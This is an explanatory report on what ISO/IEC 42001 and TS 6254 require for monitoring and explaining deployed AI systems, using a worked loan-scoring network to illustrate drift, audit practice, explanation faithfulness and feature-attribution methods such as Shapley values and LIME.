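# Monitoring and explaining deployed AI systems: what ISO/IEC 42001 asks and what explanations of deep networks can deliver

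## What it means to explain and to monitor an AI system

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing artificial intelligence (AI) within an organization. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023 for organizations of any size that provide or use AI products or services (ISO/IEC, 2023). Under the standard, organizations monitor the AI systems they run, and they treat explainability as a possible objective and a lack of it as a source of risk. Many of those systems are deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. Engineers can look up every number inside such a network but only partly understand how the numbers produce an answer. How much an organization can explain and monitor therefore depends a good deal on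 what "explain" and "monitor" mean, and the standards use both terms more loosely than most readers would expect.

### From input to output in a deep network

A deep network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. For a loan application the inputs might be income, existing debts and years in the current job; engineers call each of these measurable properties an input feature. The numbers pass through a stack of layers, each made of many small units, and every unit does the same kind of sum. It multiplies each number arriving from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. With x for the incoming numbers, W for the table of weights and b for the constants, a layer computes

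max(0, Wx + b)

and the next layer takes the result as its own x. (The rule about negative totals is one common choice among several.) The last layer puts out a score, such as an estimated risk of default.

A training program sets the network's weights, usually starting from random values. It runs the network on past cases, compares each output with the known answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, working back from the last layer to the first. Engineers call this backpropagation, and they repeat it until the errors stop shrinking.

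Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a neural network that has two units. The network receives the percentage of the applicant's income that goes on debt repayments and the percentage of past borrowers in the applicant's postcode who defaulted. Unit A subtracts 4 from the postcode percentage, unit B subtracts 50 from the debt percentage, and each outputs zero if the result is negative. The risk score is 2A + 3B, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6. An applicant with a debt percentage of 45 and a postcode percentage of 9 gets A = 5 and B = 0, so the score is 10 and the lender refuses the loan.

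The applicant's debts had no effect on the decision, because the debt unit, unit B, outputs zero for any debt share up to 50. Someone reading the weights might still conclude that debts caused the rejection, since the debt unit has a weight of 3 and the postcode unit has a weight of 2.

A patient reader can still work this out for a network with two units. A working network may have thousands of units in a layer, each combining all the numbers from the layer below, and the next layer combines those results again. Large language models have billions of weights, and a single weight in the middle connects one nameless quantity to another. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that one could explain any prediction by giving the full chain of functions that produced it, but a human could do nothing with that explanation. The applicant who wants to know why the lender refused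 the loan needs something much shorter than the calculation, and whoever shortens it has to choose what to leave out.

### Explainability, transparency and the kinds of explanation

Researchers have used terms for explaining AI systems inconsistently. In September 2025, ISO and IEC published a guidance document, TS 6254, partly to make their use more consistent. ISO/IEC (2025) define a system as explainable if it lets a particular group of people understand the reasons for what it does. A system can therefore be explainable to its developers but not to the people it scores.

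Transparency, a separate property from explainability, means communicating appropriate information about a system to the people concerned. A lender that publishes its network's training data, error rates and known limitations is being transparent, but that information does not explain why the lender refused a particular applicant.

A *local* explanation describes how the model reached one prediction, such as "Your postcode raised your score by 10". A *global* explanation describes how the model makes predictions in general, such as a list of the rules the network follows for all applicants. A *post hoc* explanation comes from analysing a model after training. Most attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output, are post hoc.

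The alternative is to build a model that needs no such analysis. ISO/IEC call a model intrinsically interpretable when its criteria and decision process are held in an intelligible form. A points scorecard on one sheet of paper is an example. Access to the model's contents is not enough, and according to a note to the definition, a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify. The everyday phrase "black box" can therefore mean either a *closed* box, from which an outsider can obtain only the outputs, or an *opaque* box, which lacks intrinsic interpretability. A deep network whose owner has published every weight online is opaque but not closed.

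### Rationale and justification

The most important distinction in TS 6254 is between a *rationale* and a *justification*. A rationale is information on which the decision was based. For a single decision, it identifies one or more causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision among the possible ones, "without assumption on the set of causes" that affected the process. An explanation is either of the two, expressed in a way humans can understand.

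If the lender in the earlier example has a written policy of refusing anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40 percent of income, it could send the refused applicant either of two letters.

| | The letter gives a rationale | The letter gives a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Too many past borrowers in your postcode defaulted | Your repayments take 45 percent of your income, above our limit of 40 |
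| Is the statement true? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it affect the network's score? | Yes, it supplied all 10 points | No |
| If the applicant changes it | At a postcode figure of 5 the score falls to 2 and the loan goes through | At a debt share of 20 the score is still 10 and the lender still refuses |

The second letter contains no false statement, and its reason is enough for a refusal under the policy. It meets the definition of an explanation. The word "reasons" in the definition of explainability does not require the stricter sense, because ISO/IEC state in the overview that reasons are rationales or justifications. A system that produced only letters like the second one could still count as explainable.

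The second letter lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and pointed out that either can occur without the other. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The harm depends on the judge's belief. A justification doesn't mislead anyone about the model if it is labeled as a justification and not as an account of the model's reasoning, but letters to loan applicants seldom carry such a label.

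There is still a good case for accepting justifications as explanations, because people ask for explanations for different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a refusal is defensible under the lender's own rules can learn that from the second letter. ISO/IEC also note that several influential paths often run from input to output, and that an explanation for an end user can focus on what that person controls, putting comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. But advice about what to change must at least be accurate about what the change would do. The applicant can control the debt share and mostly cannot control the postcode, but paying off the debts would not change the outcome.

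The same tension exists among the objectives that TS 6254 sets for explainability. Two of them, finding the cause of an incorrect decision and making sure that the system decided for the right reasons, require a rationale. A justification can achieve a third, strengthening confidence in the system, even when the system doesn't deserve that confidence. The drafters were aware of this danger. The annex on concerns and limitations in the draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March 2025 has headings for confirmation bias, over-interpretation and "excessive persuasion".

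Checking faithfulness is easy in the two-unit network, where one can change an input and redo the sum. It is much harder in a large network, and one shortcut is to check the outputs instead. TS 6254 uses the term *behavioural accuracy* for how well the decisions that an explanation leads to agree with the system's decisions. If people in high-default postcodes also tend to carry heavy debts, the rule "refuse above 40 percent" could reproduce most of the network's refusals and score well on behavioural accuracy while describing the wrong mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the steps inside the model. Researchers cannot observe explanatory faithfulness directly,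 so they rely on stand-in measures. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, so validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

### Monitoring, drift and labels

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), which has the same text as the international edition, defines monitoring very broadly as "determining the status of a system, a process or an activity". This covers both watching whether a server is running and checking each quarter whether the loan network still predicts defaults. The kind that matters most here is performance monitoring, which means repeatedly measuring whether a deployed system still does its task as well as its owner intended.

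A system can get worse even if nobody changes it, because conditions change after it is trained. Engineers call this drift. If the lender starts advertising to students, the network receives applications unlike those in its training data, which is *data drift*. In a recession, the applications may look the same as before while people with the same income and debts default more often. This is *concept drift*, because the relationship between the inputs and the right answer has changed.

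Checking whether drift has made predictions worse requires ground-truth labels, the right answers for individual cases. These often arrive late. The lender learns whether a borrower repays only after months or years, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. For a language model that drafts letters, there may be no single right answer, so a person has to judge each draft. Without labels, the lender can still detect data drift at once by comparing this month's applications with last year's, but a change in the inputs doesn't necessarily mean the predictions are worse. Concept drift can leave the inputs looking normal, in which case the lender needs labels to detect it.

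Performance monitoring and explanation also detect different faults. A network that relies entirely on postcodes may predict defaults well enough to pass every accuracy check, and only a faithful explanation would reveal this reliance. The lender would still need performance monitoring to discover that a recession had made the network's decisions bad, even with a perfect explanation of each one.

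### Emergent behaviour

Explaining and monitoring an AI system are both harder when it does something nobody specified. People call such behaviour emergent, and one of its two origins is training. A language model that learns to predict the next word may also learn to translate, although no engineer wrote a translation rule or set translation as the goal. The ability lies somewhere in the weights, and the model's developers discover it by testing.

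The other origin is interaction between models. Suppose one bookseller's program always sets its price 25 percent above a rival's, and the rival's program always sets its price 1 percent below the first program's. Each round multiplies the price by about 1.24, so after ten rounds a 20-dollar book costs about 168 dollars. Each program does what its owner intended, and inspecting either one alone reveals no fault. TS 6254 allows for both origins, since a note to its definition of behaviour attributes a system's behaviour either to its models or "to their interplay". Someone studying behaviour that came from training can examine a single model, but the price spiral occurs only while both programs are running.

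### What a management-system standard certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to a family of standards for management systems. A management system is the set of connected elements an organization uses to set policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them. ISO 9001 covers quality, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* divides the family into standards that contain requirements and those that only offer guidance, and puts ISO/IEC 42001 in the first group. Organizations can be certified only against standards that contain requirements. An organization can audit itself, a customer or other interested party can audit it, or an independent body can audit it and issue a certificate.

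Outside certification bodies, not ISO, issue certificates. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published separate rules, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that audit AI management systems.

A product test, such as a car crash test, measures the product itself. An auditor of a management system examines policies, records and processes, and may find all of them in order without measuring how often the organization's AI system is wrong. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, an older joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, an association of the bodies that accredit certifiers), states that the quality standard sets requirements for an organization's management system, "not for its products", and that a certificate does not imply that the product itself is certified. The statement concerns ISO 9001, but ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure and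 focus on the organization.

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence, prepared ISO/IEC 42001 and later TS 6254. National standards bodies take part in its work. Voting on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). The European committee CEN approved the published standard (ISO/IEC, 2023), without modification, as a European standard on 13 March 2026.

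That approval does not make ISO/IEC 42001 a route to compliance with the European Union's AI Act. The Act regulates AI systems as products. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), notes that existing international work often focuses on the organizations using AI and risks to their objectives, while the Act addresses risks to individuals. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires.

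### Which evidence answers which question

A certificate does not establish whether a given explanation is faithful or a given monitor works, so the evidence has to come from other sources. Mathematical proofs can establish limits on a whole type of explanation method, and these limits hold for every model that meets the proof's assumptions. Controlled tests can check whether methods in use find the true reason for a model's output. Researchers plant a known reason in a model and see whether the method recovers it. With language models, experimenters can alter a prompt and check whether the model's stated reasons mention what changed its answer, or they can intervene on the activity inside the network. Studies of emergent behaviour can help show what testing one model in advance can miss.

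To test whether explanations help people, researchers run trials in which some participants receive explanations and others do not, then compare their decisions. Records from deployed systems can show how performance changes over time and whether monitoring detects the changes. Surveys report what organizations say they do, which may overstate their practice. Court cases show what judges have accepted as an explanation when someone's loan, job or liberty depended on it.

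## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and what it only suggests

An auditor checks an organization against the wording of ISO/IEC 42001, so its verbs matter. In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under the "shall" clauses, every certified organization has to monitor something, but it largely chooses what. An organization can leave out the control on monitoring AI systems in operation if it justifies doing so. The standard does not require anyone to explain an AI system's output.

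### Three levels of obligation

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which take up about 12 of the 52 pages in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. They cover the organization's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An organization that claims conformity has to meet all of these requirements.

Annex A is a four-page table of 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or modify a risk. According to the annex's introduction, organizations need not use every control and may design others, even though each control contains the word "shall" and so reads like a requirement. Under Clause 6.1.3, an organization assesses its AI risks, decides how to treat them and works out which controls the treatment needs. It then compares its list with Annex A to check that no necessary control is missing, and adds its own controls where Annex A falls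 short.

The result is a statement of applicability, a document that lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. An organization can exclude a control because its risk assessment found no need for it, or because no external rule requires it. These reasons are examples, so others may be acceptable. Designated managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

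Annex B, the longest part of the standard at 25 pages, gives guidance on implementing each control. It is labelled "normative", which usually means binding, but nearly everything in it is a "should" or a "can". (One control, on data preparation, keeps its "shall" when Annex B repeats it, probably by oversight.) Under clause 6.1.3, organizations have to consider the guidance, but they "do not have to document or justify" leaving it out. An auditor can therefore ask whether a lender has looked at the guidance on drift, but can't insist that the lender follow it.

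Annexes C and D are informative. Annex C lists objectives and sources of risk that an organization may want to consider, and Annex D discusses using the AI management system in different sectors and alongside other management standards.

### Monitoring

Clause 9.1 is the main requirement on monitoring. An organization must determine what it needs to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, when to measure, and when to analyse the results. It must keep evidence of the results and evaluate the performance and effectiveness of its AI management system.

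Clause 9.1 doesn't specify any quantity that every organization must measure. It also leaves open how much of the required monitoring must cover the AI systems themselves. According to a note in the definitions, "performance" can refer to the results of using AI systems or to the results of the management system, depending on context. An organization could measure only the management system, for example by counting staff trained and audit findings closed. Clause 9.1 alone doesn't rule this out, but it would be hard to defend if the organization's own risk assessment listed model failure as a serious risk.

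Several other clauses make this slightly stricter. Under clause 6.2, the organization must set AI objectives, monitor them and, if practicable, make them measurable. Under clause 8.1, it must implement its chosen operational controls, monitor whether they work, and consider corrective action if they don't. So a lender that relies on a quarterly accuracy check has to find out whether the check detects problems. Clause 8.1 also covers processes, products and services from outside, so a model bought from a supplier remains within the management system. Clause 8.2 requires new risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur.

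Clause 9.2 requires internal audits to check whether the management system meets the standard and the organization's own requirements. The organization must choose auditors for their objectivity and impartiality. Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the system at planned intervals, looking at trends in monitoring results, audit results and nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement). These duties make it difficult to collect measurements and never look at them, but they don't ensure that the measurements are good.

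Annex A deals more directly with the deployed model. Control A.6.2.6 requires an organization to define and document what it needs for the ongoing operation of an AI system, and "at the minimum, this should include system and performance monitoring", along with repairs, updates and support. The wording is odd because a minimum is normally compulsory and "should" is not. An organization that adopts the control and then does no performance monitoring would struggle to justify the omission, but the drafters could have removed the ambiguity by writing "shall".

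Control A.6.2.8 covers event logs, which a system records automatically as it runs. The organization decides at which stages of the system's life to keep them, but at a minimum they are kept while the system is in use. The guidance suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside the intended range. An investigator can use such a log to establish that the network scored a given applicant at 10 on a given Tuesday, but the log doesn't contain the reason for the score.

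The most useful material on monitoring is in the guidance to A.6.2.6, where nothing binds. Three passages matter most for a deep network:

- If a system goes on learning from live data, the organization "should" monitor whether it still meets its design goals.
- If a system does not go on learning, its performance can still change because of data drift or concept drift, and monitoring "can" reveal a need for retraining. The verb is weaker here, although most of what the last section described as drift happens to systems of exactly this kind.
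- For each measure of performance, the organization should consider which values are acceptable, drawing on experts' advice and on what people expect from existing practice without AI.

The guidance also recommends examining how measures depend on one another, testing under conditions close to real use, and sometimes deliberately feeding in faulty data to see how performance suffers. An engineer could build a respectable monitoring programme from this guidance, but an organization could also consider it and choose to do much less, without having to explain why in writing.

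### Explainability

None of the 38 controls mentions explainability, and neither do clauses 4 to 10, even in 6.1.4 to 7.5, where one might expect it. Clause 6.1.4 requires the organization to assess how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies, but does not list an unexplained decision among the possible consequences. Clause 6.2 lets the organization choose its own objectives. Clauses 7.1 to 7.3 cover resources, competence and staff awareness, and clause 7.5 covers document control. Clause 7.4 comes closest. It requires the organization to decide what it will communicate about its management system, when, how and to whom, but the organization could comply by deciding to tell applicants nothing about the reasons for decisions.

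The word, or its negative, turns up in six places, none of them binding.

| Where | Status | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Background | Automatic decisions made in a "non-explainable way" can need special management, and a lack of explainability can warrant different safeguards |
| B.5.4 | Guidance | "Transparency and explainability" is one of eight areas to consider when assessing impact on individuals |
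| B.7.2 | Guidance | Data management can include the ability to explain how data determine an output, if the system "requires transparency and explainability" |
| B.9.3 | Guidance | Explainability is one of nine possible objectives for responsible use |
| C.2.11 | Information | As an objective, it concerns explaining the important factors that influence a system's results, in a way humans understand |
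| C.3.2 | Information | A lack of transparency and explainability can be a source of risk |

The passage in B.7.2 is nearly circular, because it applies only to systems that require explainability and the organization decides which ones do. The heading of C.3.2 mentions both transparency and explainability, but its text is about failing to give people "appropriate information", which is transparency. C.2.11 is more demanding than it looks, because it describes what TS 6254 calls a rationale. The earlier letter citing the applicant's debts would fall short of it, but C.2.11 is in an informative annex, so organizations don't have to meet it.

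Some of the guidance bears on explanation without using the word. In B.6.2.4, on testing, the criteria an organization should define may include ways to evaluate whether people who make decisions from a system's outputs, or are subject to those decisions, "can adequately interpret the AI system outputs". The organization should also decide how often to repeat the evaluation. This is a good suggestion because it involves testing understanding on actual people, including those affected by the decisions. But people can interpret an output without knowing the reasons for it. A loan officer who knows that a score of 10 means roughly one chance in five of default has interpreted the score adequately, but may have no idea how the system produced it.

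Control A.6.2.7 requires the organization to determine what technical documentation each group needs, including users, partners and supervisory authorities, and to provide it in a suitable form. A.8.2 requires it to give users of the system the information they need. The guidance to A.8.2 calls it critical that users understand how the system works. It suggests covering items such as the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and how to override it, but does not list reasons for individual decisions. The user of a credit model is also the loan officer rather than the applicant, who is classed as an "AI subject". For interested parties in general, A.8.5 only requires the organization to determine what it is obliged to report.

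A crosswalk from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests the same. It matches each item in NIST's AI risk framework with parts of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The item on monitoring a system in production is matched with clause 9.1 and the guidance on monitoring and event logs, which fit it well. The item that begins "The AI model is explained, validated, and documented" is matched only with guidance, on the origin of data, deployment, technical documentation and information for users. The crosswalk may be slightly incomplete, since B.6.2.4 and B.9.3 would also have been reasonable entries, but neither would have added a requirement.

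Clause 10.2, which is binding, could in some cases force an organization to look inside a model. When a nonconformity occurs, the organization must evaluate whether it needs to remove the cause, and must determine what the cause was. If a lender's own rules limit error rates and the rates exceed that limit, the lender has to find out why. The cause might be a broken data feed, which the lender can identify without understanding the network. If every feed is fine, the lender may well have to investigate the model itself.

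### TS 6254 as a companion

ISO/IEC 42001 offers little help to organizations that decide to explain their systems. *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025), an announcement by the British standards body BSI, presents TS 6254 as more detailed guidance to complement ISO/IEC 42001. The two documents are only loosely connected, since ISO/IEC 42001 appeared almost two years earlier and its bibliography does not list TS 6254. An auditor could hold an organization to TS 6254 only if the organization had adopted it as one of its own rules.

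ISO/IEC sort the methods in TS 6254 into four main families:

- *Empirical analysis* studies a system through tests. Engineers break down its errors by type of case, or use ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what changes.
- *Post hoc methods*, both local and global, get the most space, about nine pages.
- *Inherently interpretable components* include legible models, meaningful models and models with explicit knowledge.
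- *Architecture- and task-driven methods* change the design of the system or its task so that it yields more to go on, for instance by having it generate a rationale as an extra output.

A shorter clause covers explanations of the data. Other parts of TS 6254 cover what different people want from explanations and each stage of a system's life, from inception to retirement. One aim that ISO/IEC attribute to users is to justify to others the actions they take based on a system's decisions. A loan officer facing an angry applicant, for example, wants to do this, and a plausible letter would serve the purpose whether or not it accurately described how the system reached its decision.

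The annex on concerns and limitations covers more than the headings mentioned earlier. The March 2025 draft groups the annex's topics under human cognitive biases, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and the communication of explanations. The biases include "abhor a vacuum", and the communication problems include information overload. The headings mostly concern what people do with an explanation or what it might leak. None is devoted to explanations that misdescribe the model, although a separate clause covers evaluation of the component that produces explanations.

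### A lender prepares for its audit

Suppose the lender from the earlier example replaces its two-unit network with a deep one that has thousands of units and 200 input features. The lender still refuses anyone who scores above 6. It approves applicants who score between 4 and 6 but marks them as watch cases. It wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it needs a monitoring plan and a statement of applicability.

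For its plan the lender picks the F1 score, which the guidance to A.6.2.6 uses as an example. F1 combines two kinds of error into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of watch cases that defaulted, FP is the number of watch cases that repaid, and FN is the number of unmarked borrowers who defaulted. In the first year the network marks 800 borrowers as watch cases, of whom 400 default, and misses another 200 defaults. F1 is 800 / (800 + 400 + 200), or 0.57. The lender's old paper scorecard reached 0.48 on the same loans, so the lender sets 0.50 as its floor. Every quarter it will calculate F1, and every week it will compare incoming applications with last year's. Its risk committee will discuss the figures within a month of each quarter's end.

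A recession follows. The network again marks 800 borrowers, and 500 of them default, but it misses 900 others who also default. F1 falls to 1,000 / (1,000 + 300 + 900), or 0.45. A watch mark has become more reliable, since 63 percent of marked borrowers now default compared with 50 percent before, but the share of all defaults that the network catches has fallen from 67 percent to 36. The guidance recommends considering how measures depend on one another because a lender that watched only the default rate among marked borrowers would think its model had improved.

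The statement of applicability covers all 38 controls. These are some of its entries, with what an auditor might conclude.

| Control | Lender's entry | Auditor's likely view |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Included, because wrong scores harm applicants and the lender | Acceptable if records show that the lender ran the tests it had planned |
| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Included, because the risk assessment rates a recession as a high risk | A fault if F1 fell below 0.50 and nobody considered acting |
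| A.6.2.8, event logs | Included, for investigating complaints | A fault if logging was off during live use |
| A.8.2, information for users | Included, because loan officers rely on the score | A manual with error rates and instructions for overriding the score could pass |
| A.10.3, suppliers | Excluded, because the lender builds its own model | A fault, because the lender buys its postcode figures from a data company |
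| Explainability | No entry | Nothing to fault, because Annex A has no such control |

The plan would also fail clause 9.1 if it set a date for calculating F1 but none for analysing the result. The lender would fail clause 9.3 if the minutes of its management review omitted monitoring trends. A more careful auditor might question whether the method gives valid results, because F1 here covers only people whom the lender approved. The network could be wrongly refusing thousands of good borrowers without any effect on the score.

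The floor of 0.50 is much harder to challenge because the standard contains no figure to compare it with. The auditor can ask how the lender chose it, and the comparison with the old scorecard is a decent answer. If the lender had chosen 0.40, the metric would not have fallen below the floor during the recession.

As the standard is worded, this lender could get its certificate without using any explanation technique. It would record in its risk assessment that nobody can say why the network refuses a particular person, and assess how this could affect applicants, since clause 6.1.2 requires it to consider consequences for individuals. It might then treat the risk by having loan officers review every refusal, and its managers would accept the remaining risk. It would also have considered the guidance in B.5.4 and B.9.3 and decided against an explainability objective. An auditor could object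 if the remaining risk was unacceptable under the lender's own criteria, or if the lender had identified the risk but neither treated nor accepted it. A law that entitled applicants to reasons would also matter, because the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.

If the lender adopts an explainability objective, Clause 6.2 then requires it to name someone responsible, decide how to evaluate the results and monitor progress. Suppose it promises that every refused applicant will receive a written reason within ten days. This promise is measurable and an auditor can check it against the files, but the lender could meet it every time with letters citing the debt limit in its written policy, even if debts played no part in the network's scores.

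### For and against the flexibility

There is a reasonable case for leaving all this to the organization, because controls should match the risks, and the same standard has to cover both a hospital's diagnostic system and a florist's spam filter. Requiring the florist to explain every output would cost the florist money and benefit nobody.

The state of explanation methods is another reason for caution about requiring a particular one. In 2023 ISO and IEC had not yet published TS 6254, their guidance on these methods, and a standard takes years to change. If the drafters had required, say, a score for each input feature, thousands of organizations would now be producing such scores for auditors, whether or not the scores reflected what their models did. Later sections describe tests and proofs that give some idea of how serious that problem could have been.

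But this flexibility also lets an organization set much of what it is audited against. It chooses its own risk criteria, minimum thresholds and objectives, and modest targets are easier to meet. Two lenders can hold the same certificate even if one tests its explanations every month and the other provides none. Loan applicants have the most reason to want explanations but no vote on these choices, although the lender must determine which of their requirements are relevant (clause 4.2) and how its system could affect them (clause 6.1.4).

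The objection about technique is strong, but it doesn't justify the drafters' decision to leave out a control for explanation. Annex A has a control for monitoring that prescribes no method or threshold. A similar control could have required each organization to decide which outputs it needs to explain, to whom, and how it will check the explanations. The florist could have excluded it in one line. The lender would have had to record a reason for excluding it, which an auditor could have read. Clause 6.1.3 still allows any organization to add such a control, but those with the most to hide are the least likely to do so.

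### Who certifies, and what the certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires each auditor to have at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, with at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need prior experience of auditing management systems and at least 24 hours of relevant training. Team leaders should normally have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication they may count information-security audits instead, because few people will have the right experience at first.

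The team as a whole must know every control in Annex A, technologies such as machine learning, and topics including risk, data quality and bias. It must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. Explainability is not among the listed competences. A year's work with AI is probably enough to check that a monitoring plan exists and that people follow it, but it is little preparation for judging whether an explanation of a deep network is faithful, which researchers themselves find hard.

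Certifiers must also be independent of their clients. They may not advise clients on AI management or risk management, carry out clients' internal audits or outsource the certification work. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. India's accreditation body, NABCB, has published a form for these checks, the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which reproduces the conflict-of-interest rules clause by clause.

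A client may withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access. A certifier can therefore complete an audit without anyone inspecting the model, if it judges the other evidence sufficient.

The certificate must give the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. The statement, unlike the certificate, shows which controls the organization left out. Clause 6.1.3 requires organizations to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a customer may have to ask and may be refused. ISO/IEC also require the certificate to state that it does not authorize the labelling of products, processes or services. ISO point out that a scheme that certifies AI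 products can still use the certificate as one input, but the product then needs its own assessment.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the draft for the standard's adoption in Europe, went out for comment on 20 November 2025. Under the foreword to the final European edition, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, standards bodies in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, had until September 2026 to give it the status of a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This duty applies only to the standards bodies, and companies remain free to ignore the standard. Companies that follow it face the same requirements as users elsewhere, and the European edition also does not address explainability.

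A revision of ISO/IEC 42001 does not seem close. In June 2026, ISO's work list for the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, showed neither a new edition nor an amendment. The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) has one working group assessing possible revisions of its existing standards within 36 months, but does not single out ISO/IEC 42001. At the time of the June list, companion standards on logging in AI systems and on human oversight had reached the final draft stage, and a guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001, numbered 42003, was at an early stage. The guide could include more about explanations, but it would not be binding.

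A certificate means that an independent body found that the organization's management system conforms to clauses 4 to 10 and to the controls the organization chose. It gives some assurance that the organization has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews monitoring results. It does not show that a model is accurate, that the minimum set for its performance is sensible or that its explanations are true.

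Some buyers of certificates make claims about their AI systems that don't follow from an audit of a management system. The webinar slides by Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati (2026), in *AI Governance and Assurance*, quote clients of the certifier BSI. A manager at a medical software company takes certification to mean that physicians can trust its system for guidance that is "reliable, accurate, and transparent". The head of another company values being able to tell banks that "it's safe to let this system review your data".

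The same slides show a different draft standard as the one for the quality system that the EU AI Act requires. They also show BSI selling model testing as a separate service, which it describes as complementary to certification. Clients hand over their models, datasets and reported performance figures, and BSI checks the figures and issues a letter and a report. Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati list bias, robustness and classification performance among the things BSI can verify, but they do not list whether a model's explanations match what the model does.

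## What mathematics says about feature-based explanations

An organization that sets an explainability objective will probably start by relating a model's output to its input features. The four most common techniques are Shapley values, local surrogate models, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations. Each has an exact definition, so researchers can prove what it does and does not reveal about a model. Many of the problems they have found arise when people use the results to answer a question the technique was not defined to answer.

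### Four techniques and one refused loan

The lender's two-unit network is small enough to work through by hand. With P for the postcode percentage and D for the debt percentage, it computes

score = 2 × max(0, P − 4) + 3 × max(0, D − 50)

The refused applicant has P = 9 and D = 45. The score is 10, and the lender refuses anyone above 6.

*Shapley values* come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the 1950s as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players, and here the features are the players. Engineers first choose a value function v(S), which gives the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. They then reveal the features one at a time and record how much v changes when feature i joins. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

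φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and n is the number of features. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. SHAP, a popular software tool from 2017, estimates these values.

Features that are still unknown need stand-in values. Suppose the engineers take them from a reference applicant with P = 4 and D = 60, who scores 30. Substituting the refused applicant's postcode raises the score from 30 to 40, and then substituting the debts lowers it to 10. In the other order, the debts lower the score to 0 and the postcode then raises it to 10. Either way, the postcode contributes +10 and the debts −30, which add up to the difference of −20 between the two applicants' scores.

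For *integrated gradients*, engineers move in a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x and add up how steeply the output responds to each feature on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As D goes from 60 to 45, the debt term's slope is 3 until D reaches 50, two-thirds of the way along, and 0 after that. The average slope is 2, so the attribution to debts is −15 × 2 = −30. This matches the Shapley value because the network adds a postcode term to a debt term. The two methods can disagree when features interact. If a model outputs x₁ × x₂² and the reference is (0, 0), the Shapley values for the input (1, 1) are both 1/2, while integrated gradients gives 1/3 and 2/3.

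*LIME* is the best-known local surrogate method. An engineer samples inputs z close to the applicant's, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula a + w·z that imitates the results. In a common version, the fit minimizes

average of (f(z) − a − w·z)² + λ‖w‖²

The weights w are the explanation, and the λ term keeps them small. If λ is zero and every sample has debts below 50 and a postcode figure above 4, the fit is perfect and gives the postcode a weight of 2 and the debts a weight of 0. If the engineer samples more widely, some debts exceed 50 and the weight for debts rises above zero.

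A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. Formally, it is the x′ that minimizes a distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 6.

| Technique | Question it answers | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | How do the features share the gap between this score and a reference score? | Postcode +10, debts −30 |
| Integrated gradients | How does that gap build up along a straight line from the reference? | Postcode +10, debts −30 |
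| LIME | Which linear formula best imitates the network near this applicant? | 2 points per point of postcode figure, nothing for debts |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would alter the decision? | A postcode figure of 7 instead of 9 |

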